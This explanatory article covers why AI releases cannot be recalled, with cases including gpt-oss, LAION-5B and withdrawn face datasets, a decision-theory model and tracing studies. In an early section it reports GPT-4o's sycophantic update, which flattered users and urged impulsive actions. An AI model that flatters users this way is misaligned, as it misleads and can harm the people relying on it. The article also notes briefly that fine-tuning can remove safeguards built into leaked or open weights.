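# Irreversible Release of Datasets, Model Weights and AI-Generated Content

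## What it means for a release to be irreversible

A release is irreversible when the maker can stop distributing something but cannot get back the copies that other people already hold. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises with training datasets, the files that make up a trained model, and the pictures, video and text that models produce. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released two products within four months of each other in 2025, one of which was reversible and the other irreversible.

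In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see a problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time, and none of them had to do anything to get the previous version back.

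In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download. If a similar fault had turned up in this model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have made them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published on the day of release, acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the model to do harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or "to revoke access". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, draw the same comparison with GPT-4o and put the downloads of gpt-oss-120b from the hosting site Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

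OpenAI's checks before launch missed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but no test measured flattery. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. Public use exposed the problem within about three days. OpenAI could still replace the model on its own servers, but if the model had been downloadable, the company could not have replaced the copies people had already taken.

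### Datasets, weights and copies

A dataset is a collection of examples that a model learns from, such as captioned photographs or the text of books. Training on it produces weights, the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output. Weights are stored as ordinary files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face holds 196 gigabytes of files. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. A single external hard drive can hold either. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it.

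The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers do this before launch. OpenAI describes training GPT-4o on ideal responses written by people or other models, then scoring the model's own responses and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Anyone who has the weights can do the same with their own examples and scores. Some companies also sell fine-tuning on their own servers, where, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out, they can inspect the customer's examples.

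A hosted model is one that people can use only through the servers of its developer or another provider. The operator can monitor how people use the model, change it, or switch it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor how they use it. For example, OpenAI states on its help pages that it does not receive the data people send to gpt-oss models they run themselves, unless they choose to share it.

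A copy can be a mirror or a derivative. A mirror is an unchanged copy hosted by someone other than the original publisher. For instance, Red Hat AI hosts *gpt-oss-120b* under its own Hugging Face account, so that copy would remain available if OpenAI deleted its page. A derivative is a new dataset or model built from an earlier one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, for example, describes versions of the gpt-oss models that OpenAI fine-tuned to classify content according to a policy the user supplies. Derivatives are harder to find than mirrors because they often have different names, and a model trained on a dataset may not contain any of the dataset's files for a search to match.

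### The three tasks of recall

To recall a released item in full, its maker would have to stop new copies, destroy existing ones, and undo the item's effects on whatever people have built from it. The maker can close its own download page without help, but stopping copying from elsewhere requires each host to carry out a takedown, which removes the item from that host's platform only. Destroying existing copies requires the consent of every holder, including those the maker will never identify. Undoing the effects requires the consent of everyone with a derivative and also a technique that works, because deleting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

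*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that a developer and the sites that distribute its weights can together stop further access, but cannot revoke the copies already released. *The Closing Window* argues that even a state that had deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove this to other states. A file contains no record of how many times it has been copied, and ordinary training spreads copies widely because developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save intermediate versions. The paper calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

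The obvious technique for undoing the effects of a release is unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European guidelines for anonymising personal data, notes that exact unlearning requires retraining at least part of the model, which is expensive if the model is large. Unlearning also produces a new set of weights and leaves downloaded copies of the old set unchanged.

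Measured against these tasks, the GPT-4o update was not a release in the strict sense, because no one outside OpenAI's control held a copy of the model. But users did keep its output. For several days the model had validated people's doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the rollback could not retract the advice it had already given.

### Four examples

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, which the German non-profit LAION published for research. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. According to its announcement of a cleaned version (LAION, 2024), LAION then took down every accessible copy and derivative it knew of. This prevented new copies from those sources, but LAION could only urge people to delete or clean copies held elsewhere.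 LAION's *Questions, answered* says the organisation cannot act on "past releases that circulate via torrents", meaning files that users pass directly to one another without a central host.

LAION had an advantage because its dataset holds links rather than pictures. When a website deletes a picture, the link to it goes dead in every copy of the dataset. By August 2024 LAION had removed 2,236 suspect links, and it estimated that about 1,228 of them were already dead. Anyone who had downloaded the pictures before they were deleted would still have them.

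Holders of older derivative datasets could also partly repair them by comparing them with the cleaned version and deleting whatever it lacked. This did not repair models already trained on the older data. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn next. One of them, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, stayed easily available on Hugging Face until late August 2024, eight months after the dataset went offline.

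**Open weights.** OpenAI could delete its gpt-oss-120b page and ask Hugging Face and Red Hat to do the same, which would make new copies scarcer. But the model's Apache 2.0 licence gives everyone an irrevocable right to redistribute it, so a mirror's host could lawfully refuse. Existing copies would still work, as would every model fine-tuned from them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which comes from developers of open models, calls open release one-directional.

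**Leaked weights.** If an intruder copies the weights of a hosted model and passes them on, the developer can fix the security hole and demand takedowns. Its legal claim would be stronger than OpenAI's over gpt-oss, because it never licensed the weights to anyone. But it may learn of the leak late, and the people with copies have good reason to hide them. It also can't control the models they fine-tune from those copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of open weights, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

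**A generated image.** Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a real woman without her consent and posts it. The site removes the post, and other sites can block the same file through hash matching, which recognises known images by comparing short digital fingerprints (LAION found its suspect links this way, using 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations). Copies on people's phones survive, edited versions may escape the match, and a web-scraped dataset may have included the picture before it came down. Unlike in the other three cases, even destroying every copy would not protect her, because anyone with the generator and a photograph of her can make a similar picture. She is also the person who most wants the picture recalled, but she never controlled it.

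### Irreversible does not mean uncontrollable

Full recall fails in all four examples, but a takedown still has some effect in each. It can make an item harder to find, slower to spread, or riskier to use. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can still get it from someone who rehosted or stored it.

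It is less clear how much use a withdrawal prevents. MS-Celeb-1M was a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces that has since been withdrawn. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used it after withdrawal, and reports only four on 10 December 2022. The apparent decline is uncertain because different researchers made the two counts, and the later team resorted to Google after GitHub's own search found no systems that used the data. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites research on three withdrawn image datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, that remained widely available through file sharing and derivatives. Published papers used them hundreds of times in the months after withdrawal, though use may well have declined later.

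Legal risk can lead people to delete copies that takedown requests cannot reach. Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* reports that a former Meta researcher testified to downloading Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and later deleting his copy "due to all this litigation". Meta disputes his account. If he is right, lawsuits led to the deletion of one such copy. They had no effect on the models that Meta admits it trained on Books3.

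Whether partial control is enough depends on the harm. A takedown that halves the use of an item helps considerably when the damage grows with the number of users, as it does when hundreds of projects use a face dataset. But a takedown achieves little if it deters everyone except one capable and determined person who could do the damage alone.

### Deliberate releases and leaks

OpenAI chose to release gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Until then, it could withhold the model or test it, as it did by fine-tuning it the way an attacker might. When a model leaks, the developer doesn't choose the date, and any precautions it was saving for a later public release are missing. The consequences then depend on choices the developer made long before the leak: which material it trained the model on, which safeguards it built into the weights, how many copies existed and who could access them.

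Companies that host their models may not have chosen their safeguards with a leak in mind. Casper and colleagues say these companies rely on a mix of training, software that screens requests and answers, and action against users who break the rules. If the model's weights leak, only the effects of training remain, and enough fine-tuning can undo them.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but weights can also get out through someone who received them legitimately. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* therefore counts weights shared with a single known partner among releases that the maker cannot withdraw. The maker chooses the partner and when to share the weights, but then depends on the partner's honesty and security. Journalists also use "leak" for less serious incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users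 leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that people had reached a restricted model by guessing its location. A developer can cut off that kind of access as long as the weights stay on its servers.

Several kinds of evidence bear on what a maker can still do after a release and what it has to do beforehand. Decision theory can be used to calculate the value of keeping a choice open, though the probabilities have to come from elsewhere. Tracing studies measure how much withdrawn datasets are still used in later papers and code, but they can only count public use. Case records of withdrawn and leaked weights show how fast copies spread and what companies tried, but the cases are few and were not selected to be representative. Audits test whether platforms remove generated images on request, and how long they take. Laboratory experiments can establish whether a method for removing knowledge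 from a model, or for building a safeguard into its weights, withstands the attacks that researchers thought to try. Records of staged releases show what developers learned at each stage while they could still stop. Statutes, licences and company policies set out who has a duty to withdraw what, but they don't establish whether withdrawal is possible.

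## Decision theory on acts that cannot be undone

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value irreversible choices, mostly by thinking about land. If a government clears a forest for farming and the forest later turns out to have been valuable, nobody can put it back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more about the consequences should be slower to clear the land than one who does not. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road through public forests around Paris and reached a similar result, which he named the irreversibility effect.

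Cost-benefit analysts usually compare expected values, the probability-weighted averages of the possible outcomes. This understates the case for keeping the forest, because a government that waits can still clear it next year, once biologists have studied it, whereas clearing it now is permanent. When useful information is on its way, the expected value of the irreversible option therefore has to be higher by at least the value of the lost choice.

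Economists call the worth of that choice the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it with two periods. The decision-maker acts in period 1 and learns the facts, θ, at the start of period 2. If B(0, θ) is the period-2 benefit of a preserved forest and B(1, θ) that of a cleared one, then:

quasi-option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

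E stands for expected value. The first term is what the decision-maker gets on average by learning the facts and then picking the better option. The second is what they get on average by picking the option that looks better on average, without learning the facts. The difference cannot be negative, because someone with information is free to ignore it, and it is zero when nothing they could learn would change their choice. Fisher notes that the difference applies even to people who are indifferent to risk.

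### A worked example

In this example with illustrative numbers, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Having the model available is worth 10 to society in period 1. In period 2, it is worth another 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 people find a harmful use for the model and its value to society is −150. A developer who waits will know by period 2 which case is true.

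| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, without recall | 10 | 9 − 15 | 4 |
| Release now, with recall | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now without recall has a positive expected value, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But waiting is worth more than twice as much, because the developer gives up 10 in period 1 and avoids an expected loss of 15 in period 2. Release with recall is best, because society gets the early benefit and the developer withdraws the model if it turns out to be harmful. The ability to recall is worth 15 here, which equals the expected harm it prevents, assuming the recall is perfect and happens before any damage occurs.

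If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble in period 2, now worth 9 − 15 = −6, and would decline it. Waiting would then be worth 0, so releasing at once, which is worth 4, is better.

The quasi-option value in this example is 9, the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it. It can also be read as a rise in the period-1 benefit needed to justify release. A developer who ignores the chance to learn would release whenever that benefit exceeded 6, while one who considers it needs more than 15. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this gap as a shadow tax on the irreversible act. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the same name for the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment, which here is 9 − 4 = 5. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and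 Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling the rise in the required benefit a "quasi-option tax" to distinguish the two. Both measures favour waiting in this case.

Neither amounts to a ban on irreversible acts. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never ruled out such acts and held only that irreversibility lowers their net benefit. If the model were worth 20 in period 1, releasing it immediately would be right even with the option of waiting.

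### What waiting has to teach

Developers rarely learn everything by waiting. Suppose that during the delay the developer runs a test that catches a harmful model with probability s and never flags a harmless one. Waiting is then worth 9 − 15(1 − s), which is better than immediate release only if s is above two thirds. If the test catches half of harmful models, waiting is worth only 1.5. The case for delay therefore depends on the quality of the tests at least as much as on the size of the danger. OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o missed its flattery because none measured it, and another month of the same checks might have missed it too.

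People can learn some facts only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of offshore oil, where a company must drill some wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, as earlier critics of Arrow and Fisher had argued. But they ask whether the information can be had any other way, and how much development it takes to get it. In their view, people usually discover a project's environmental costs through separate research, which they can do while the land is still intact.

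A developer can learn a good deal without releasing anything by fine-tuning its own model as an attacker would, but predicting what millions of users will do is much harder. Hosted access provides some of that information while the developer can still change course, as OpenAI did within days. It does not reveal what people would do with the weights on their own machines.

### Rivals and marginal risk

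So far, only the developer could make the model available. If a rival may also release an equivalent model in period 2, with probability q, waiting might not prevent the harm. Waiting is then worth 9 if the rival does not release and −6 if it does, for an expected value of 9 − 15q. Immediate release is still worth 4, as long as a second equivalent model adds no further harm. Releasing now is therefore better when q exceeds one third.

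This is one version of the argument from marginal risk, which holds that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* breaks the assessment into six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state the uncertainties. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, only one completed all six steps.

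The method does not always favour release. The paper, published in February 2024, rated the marginal risk of using open models to find software vulnerabilities as low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. But it found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent, because people could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person, easily get round the safeguards and run the result on a laptop. By the paper's own account, its framework leaves out dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

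How much a model release appears to add depends heavily on which rival models and other benchmarks it is compared with. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as the leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on a test of practical biological knowledge, so it added little compared with them. But the best models on that test, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts, and OpenAI still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

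Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each of 20 successive releases raises the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, together they raise it by ten points, though nobody approved a ten-point increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* addresses this problem by separating two baselines. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, or with the most dangerous models already available, and the second baseline rises with every release. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies or regulators have to fix a tolerable level of total risk before they measure additions to it. For open weights, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects any policy that justifies each release by comparison with the one before. Accumulation matters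 more for open weights because a developer that finds the total risk too high cannot take back earlier releases.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum also acknowledges that a moving baseline could lead to "risk creep".

Some companies already reason about rivals in this way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues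 doubt that companies can judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards well enough to know whether overall risk would increase. They add that it stays the same only if harm does not grow with the number of users and if two models with different strengths are no more dangerous together than separately.

In the worked example, if a second release increased the loss in the bad outcome from 150 to 225, immediate release would be the better choice only when q exceeded two thirds.

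A further difficulty with q is that each developer's forecast affects the others' behaviour. Two developers secure the 9 if both wait, but if each thinks the other is more than one-third likely to release, both release and society gets 4. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of this outcome, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A rival's model that anyone can already download is much better evidence of q than a rival's plans.

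Governments face a similar calculation when they consider blocking a release. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes that they do so only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that a block would reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country or distributor.

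### The most optimistic holder decides

Several parties may hold a model before it becomes public, such as the developer, its partners and perhaps a thief, and any one of them can release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse what happens when every holder means well and acts on their own judgement.

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the way a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it alone. In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value, V*, plus an independent random error. If the action is harmful (V* is negative), the probability that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V*)^N, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V*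 is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a mistaken release is about 16% with one person, 50% with four and 82% with ten. The highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, even if the average estimate is accurate.

The curse also exists for reversible actions, but it is milder because others can work to undo the mistake. After one holder publishes a model's weights, the other holders cannot restore the earlier situation. The same applies to rival developers with similar models. If each had a 16% chance of releasing, three rivals would raise q to about 0.4, above the one-third threshold at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

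People who know they are in this position can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, where true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. They need not talk to each other, but each has to know roughly how many others there are, and the victim of a leak may not know. Where people can talk, a majority vote works well. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following year. Requiring unanimous consent would overcorrect, because the most pessimistic holder would decide for everyone and block good releases.

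Two of the model's assumptions may not fit AI. The first is that errors are independent. Developers who read the same test results are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten developers count as fewer than ten independent ones. The second is that everyone is public-spirited. A thief who wants to sell the weights may not care whether releasing them does any good.

A more serious objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an awkward case for their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the abolitionist Harriet Tubman, and argues that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm. Some commenters replied that technology increasingly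 allows actions with global and irreversible effects.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse is dangerous where no later stage will catch an error. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong names rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as areas that lack such a stage, and he places future AI in all three. Publishing weights removes the stage at which a developer could correct its own mistake, so by Armstrong's test it calls for more caution than offering the same model through a server.

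### The arithmetic of surviving copies

Recalling a release gets harder as the number of copies grows. If each of n copies disappears with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them disappear is 0.99^n. This is about 0.37 for 100 copies and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 copies. For an even chance of removing all 1,000, each copy would have to disappear with probability of about 0.9993.

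In practice, copies do not disappear independently. If one site hosts all 1,000 copies and there is a 99% chance that it agrees to delete them, the chance of complete removal is also 99%. The links in LAION-5B are somewhat like this, since a dead link is dead in every copy of the dataset. But if 990 holders always comply with deletion requests and ten never do, the average removal rate is still 99%, while the chance of complete removal is zero. A maker who knows only the average rate cannot tell which case applies.

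The formula also treats the number of copies as fixed. Anyone with a surviving copy can make more, and a well-publicised takedown may prompt people to save or repost a file they would otherwise have ignored. A maker that removes 99% of the copies might therefore have to start again a month later.

### The case for a release nobody can revoke

A government that wanted to take an openly released model away from its users would face the same difficulty. Supporters of open release count this in its favour, because they think users are safer when nobody can take away what they rely on. They also argue that withholding a model causes losses of its own, which may be permanent.

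Withholding a model can have irreversible effects, even though the developer can always release it later. A later release does not recover everything people would have done with the model in the meantime, and it does not help a patient who died while a useful tool was unavailable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes that several kinds of safety research need direct access to weights, and that companies have made published experiments impossible to repeat by retiring hosted models. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open models on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, and that communities can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

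The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy. Delaying action avoids irrecoverable spending on measures that may prove unnecessary, but it also allows irreversible warming, and a fair analysis has to include both. In the worked example, immediate release would be the better choice if waiting caused a permanent loss of more than 5.

Market concentration may be one such loss. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that keeping the most capable models closed would leave businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a handful of companies. Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, would allow open release by default and restrict it only on strong evidence of an unacceptable risk. Such evidence may become available only after release, but requiring proof of safety first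 could keep a harmless model closed indefinitely.

Irrevocability also benefits users. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, observe that people who run a model on their own hardware keep access to the same version and depend on nobody else, while a hosted model can change without notice. A hospital or ministry that builds on a hosted model accepts the risk that its supplier, or its supplier's government, will cut it off, as happened to users of the hosted models suspended in June 2026. Brooks calls a hosted provider's promises about access and privacy "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical assurance of holding the weights.

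Suppose that the supplier in the worked example may withdraw a harmless model in period 2, for commercial or political reasons, with probability w. If the chance of disaster is one in ten, the value of release with recall falls from 19 to 19 − 9w. Even if withdrawal is certain, this is 10, well above the 4 for irreversible release, so recall is still worth having. If the chance of disaster is one in a hundred, irreversible release is worth 10 + 9.9 − 1.5 = 18.4, and release with recall is worth 19.9 − 9.9w. Irreversible release is then better for society if w exceeds about 15%.

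This protection is uneven because large models are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost at least $200,000. Most users of such a model would rent access from a hosting company, which could also cut them off. They would still be better off than users of a closed model, because another company could host the same weights.

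### Probabilities the theory cannot supply

All of these results depend on numbers that someone has to provide. In the worked example, with the harm fixed at 150, immediate release beats waiting whenever the chance of disaster is below about 6.7%. Two careful people who put that chance at 5% and 10% would reach opposite decisions, even if they agreed on everything else. The decision depends equally on the size of the harm. At a 10% chance of disaster, immediate release is better if the harm is below 100.

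Catastrophes are rare, so there are few past cases from which to estimate their frequency. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason companies find added risk easier to measure than total risk. Much remains a matter of judgement. In *Responsibility follows control*, for example, Buytaert says that as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that made catastrophic harm much easier, but he thought it was only a matter of time.

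A developer also cannot look up the quasi-option value separately and add it to an existing estimate. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic that it is a result of a properly constructed analysis, so it is only as good as the probabilities used in that analysis. The few attempts to measure it in environmental economics have produced very different results. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they required for giving up the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

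Researchers can measure some of the missing numbers, such as how often people keep using a dataset after its maker withdraws it, but nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that has not happened.

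## Tracing studies of withdrawn datasets

Machine-learning papers usually name the datasets they use, so researchers can count how often a dataset appears in papers published after its maker withdrew it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced two withdrawn datasets and one that stayed online in this way, and later work on the subject builds on it.

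The researchers listed 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and chose three. Two of these, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, were the most cited of the datasets that had been withdrawn by their makers. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, made for research on tracking several people across cameras. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, some of them private individuals. Both went offline in April 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace raised concerns about how their makers had collected the images and how others were using them. The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), was among the most cited on the list, and because it dates from 2007, the researchers could follow its use over many years.

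Peng and colleagues listed the derivatives of the original datasets that they could find, including models trained on the data, because people who work with a derivative often cite only the paper that introduced it. They used the academic database Semantic Scholar to collect papers that cited any of these. One author then read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which had used the data, since many papers cite a dataset only to discuss it.

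| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 | 7,732 |
| Papers read | 275 | 276 | 400 |
| Papers that used the data | 114 | 179 | 152 |
| Derivative datasets found | 7 | 8 | 20 |

In 2020, the first full year after withdrawal, papers in the sample used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset. If it was representative, the full totals for that year were around 370 and 275.

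### How the data survived

MS-Celeb-1M remained available partly through mirrors. Peng and colleagues found the original dataset on the file-sharing service Academic Torrents and on Archive.org. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) report in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that someone uploaded it to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

Researchers used DukeMTMC's data more often than Microsoft's in 2020, through derivatives, although nobody seems to have kept a public mirror of the original. An earlier count by Peng and colleagues, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after June 2019, which they then gave as the withdrawal date. At least 116 of those used a derivative. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures of individual pedestrians for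 training systems to recognise the same person on different cameras. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the original's labels, which is far less work than filming and labelling people again. It was still free to download after Duke's page had gone.

A withdrawn dataset can also remain in use through models trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 of them were still available after the withdrawal. A company could use one of these models to recognise faces without holding Microsoft's photographs.

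The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found the same pattern in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures scraped from the web to train software to detect nudity. More than 120 of the pictures showed known or identified victims of child sexual abuse. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet or the classifier trained on it since it appeared on Academic Torrents in June 2019. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the Centre reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the pictures and 29 had relied on the classifier. Most of this use came before anyone had publicly identified the problem, so the figures measure how far the data spread and are little evidence of whether a withdrawal would have worked. But they suggest that a search for the pictures alone would have missed more than half of the projects that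 depended on them.

Restrictions also disappeared as people made derivatives. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited distributing the dataset or anything derived from it. Only three of the 21 GitHub projects kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 used licences that permit commercial use. Microsoft had published its licence on the dataset's website, so later users could no longer look up the terms there after it emptied the site. DukeMTMC's looser licence let anyone share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes, so the makers of DukeMTMC-ReID had permission to redistribute the footage, and Duke's later withdrawal of the dataset did not obviously cancel that permission.

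LFW shows a different problem, which is that a dataset's uses can change long after its release. In 2010 the best systems reached 84.5% accuracy on the easiest version of its task, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, and commercial use was not yet practical. By 2021 the best reached 99.9%. Commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 results added to LFW's website before 2014, and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, twelve years after release, a warning appeared on the site that companies should not use the dataset to show that their products worked. A review of LFW's risks in 2007 would probably have missed this use, and by 2019 there were too many copies and derivatives for LFW's makers to control. Makers who cannot foresee how people will use a dataset can still keep some ability to respond later if they decide before release to approve each user individually.

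### Why the counts are lower bounds

Peng and colleagues describe all their figures as lower bounds. While reading the papers, they kept coming across derivatives that were not on their list, and they knew of no systematic way to find the rest. Their collection omits papers that used and cited only an unlisted derivative.

Vague citations made the problem worse. None of the 38 datasets they examined for this purpose had a permanent identifier, and five had no name. They could not work out what was meant in 42 of 446 references to datasets. Only six of 60 papers gave a web address or similar information about where the data had been obtained. They also left use outside published research out of most of their analyses.

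### Removal without explanation

Withdrawing a dataset can reduce its use by making it hard to get or by persuading people that they should stop using it. The withdrawals had largely failed to make either dataset hard to get. Peng and colleagues think the withdrawals also failed to persuade researchers, because neither maker clearly told them to stop.

Microsoft left filler text on the MS-Celeb-1M website and told the *Financial Times* that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's page stopped loading, which could as easily have been due to an expired grant or a broken server. One of the dataset's creators apologised in Duke's student newspaper and explained that the recording had broken the university's rules on research with human subjects, but researchers elsewhere who had downloaded DukeMTMC-ReID from GitHub were unlikely to see the apology. Reviewers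 also had no official statement to cite if they wanted to object to a paper.

Peng and colleagues inferred that this confusion contributed to continued use, but they did not ask researchers why they had used the data. Recent papers suggest that confusion is only part of the explanation. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) tests its method on six datasets, three of them derived from DukeMTMC, and notes that the creators abandoned the Duke data over privacy concerns. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) also mentions the retraction, but reports results on DukeMTMC because it is one of the two datasets that the reviewed papers use most, which allows a fair comparison between them. A researcher who drops a standard test set can no longer compare a new method with older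 ones, and each new paper that reports results on the set adds to this reason for using it.

The face data also remains in use. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces, uses a cleaned derivative of MS-Celeb-1M more than seven years after Microsoft withdrew the original, and acknowledges the criticism of how Microsoft collected it. Individual examples like these cannot establish how common the practice is now. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that most of the best-known face datasets are no longer available from their original sources, but people frequently redistribute them. It also reports that two leading computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, now caution authors against using retracted data.

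### A procedure for withdrawing datasets

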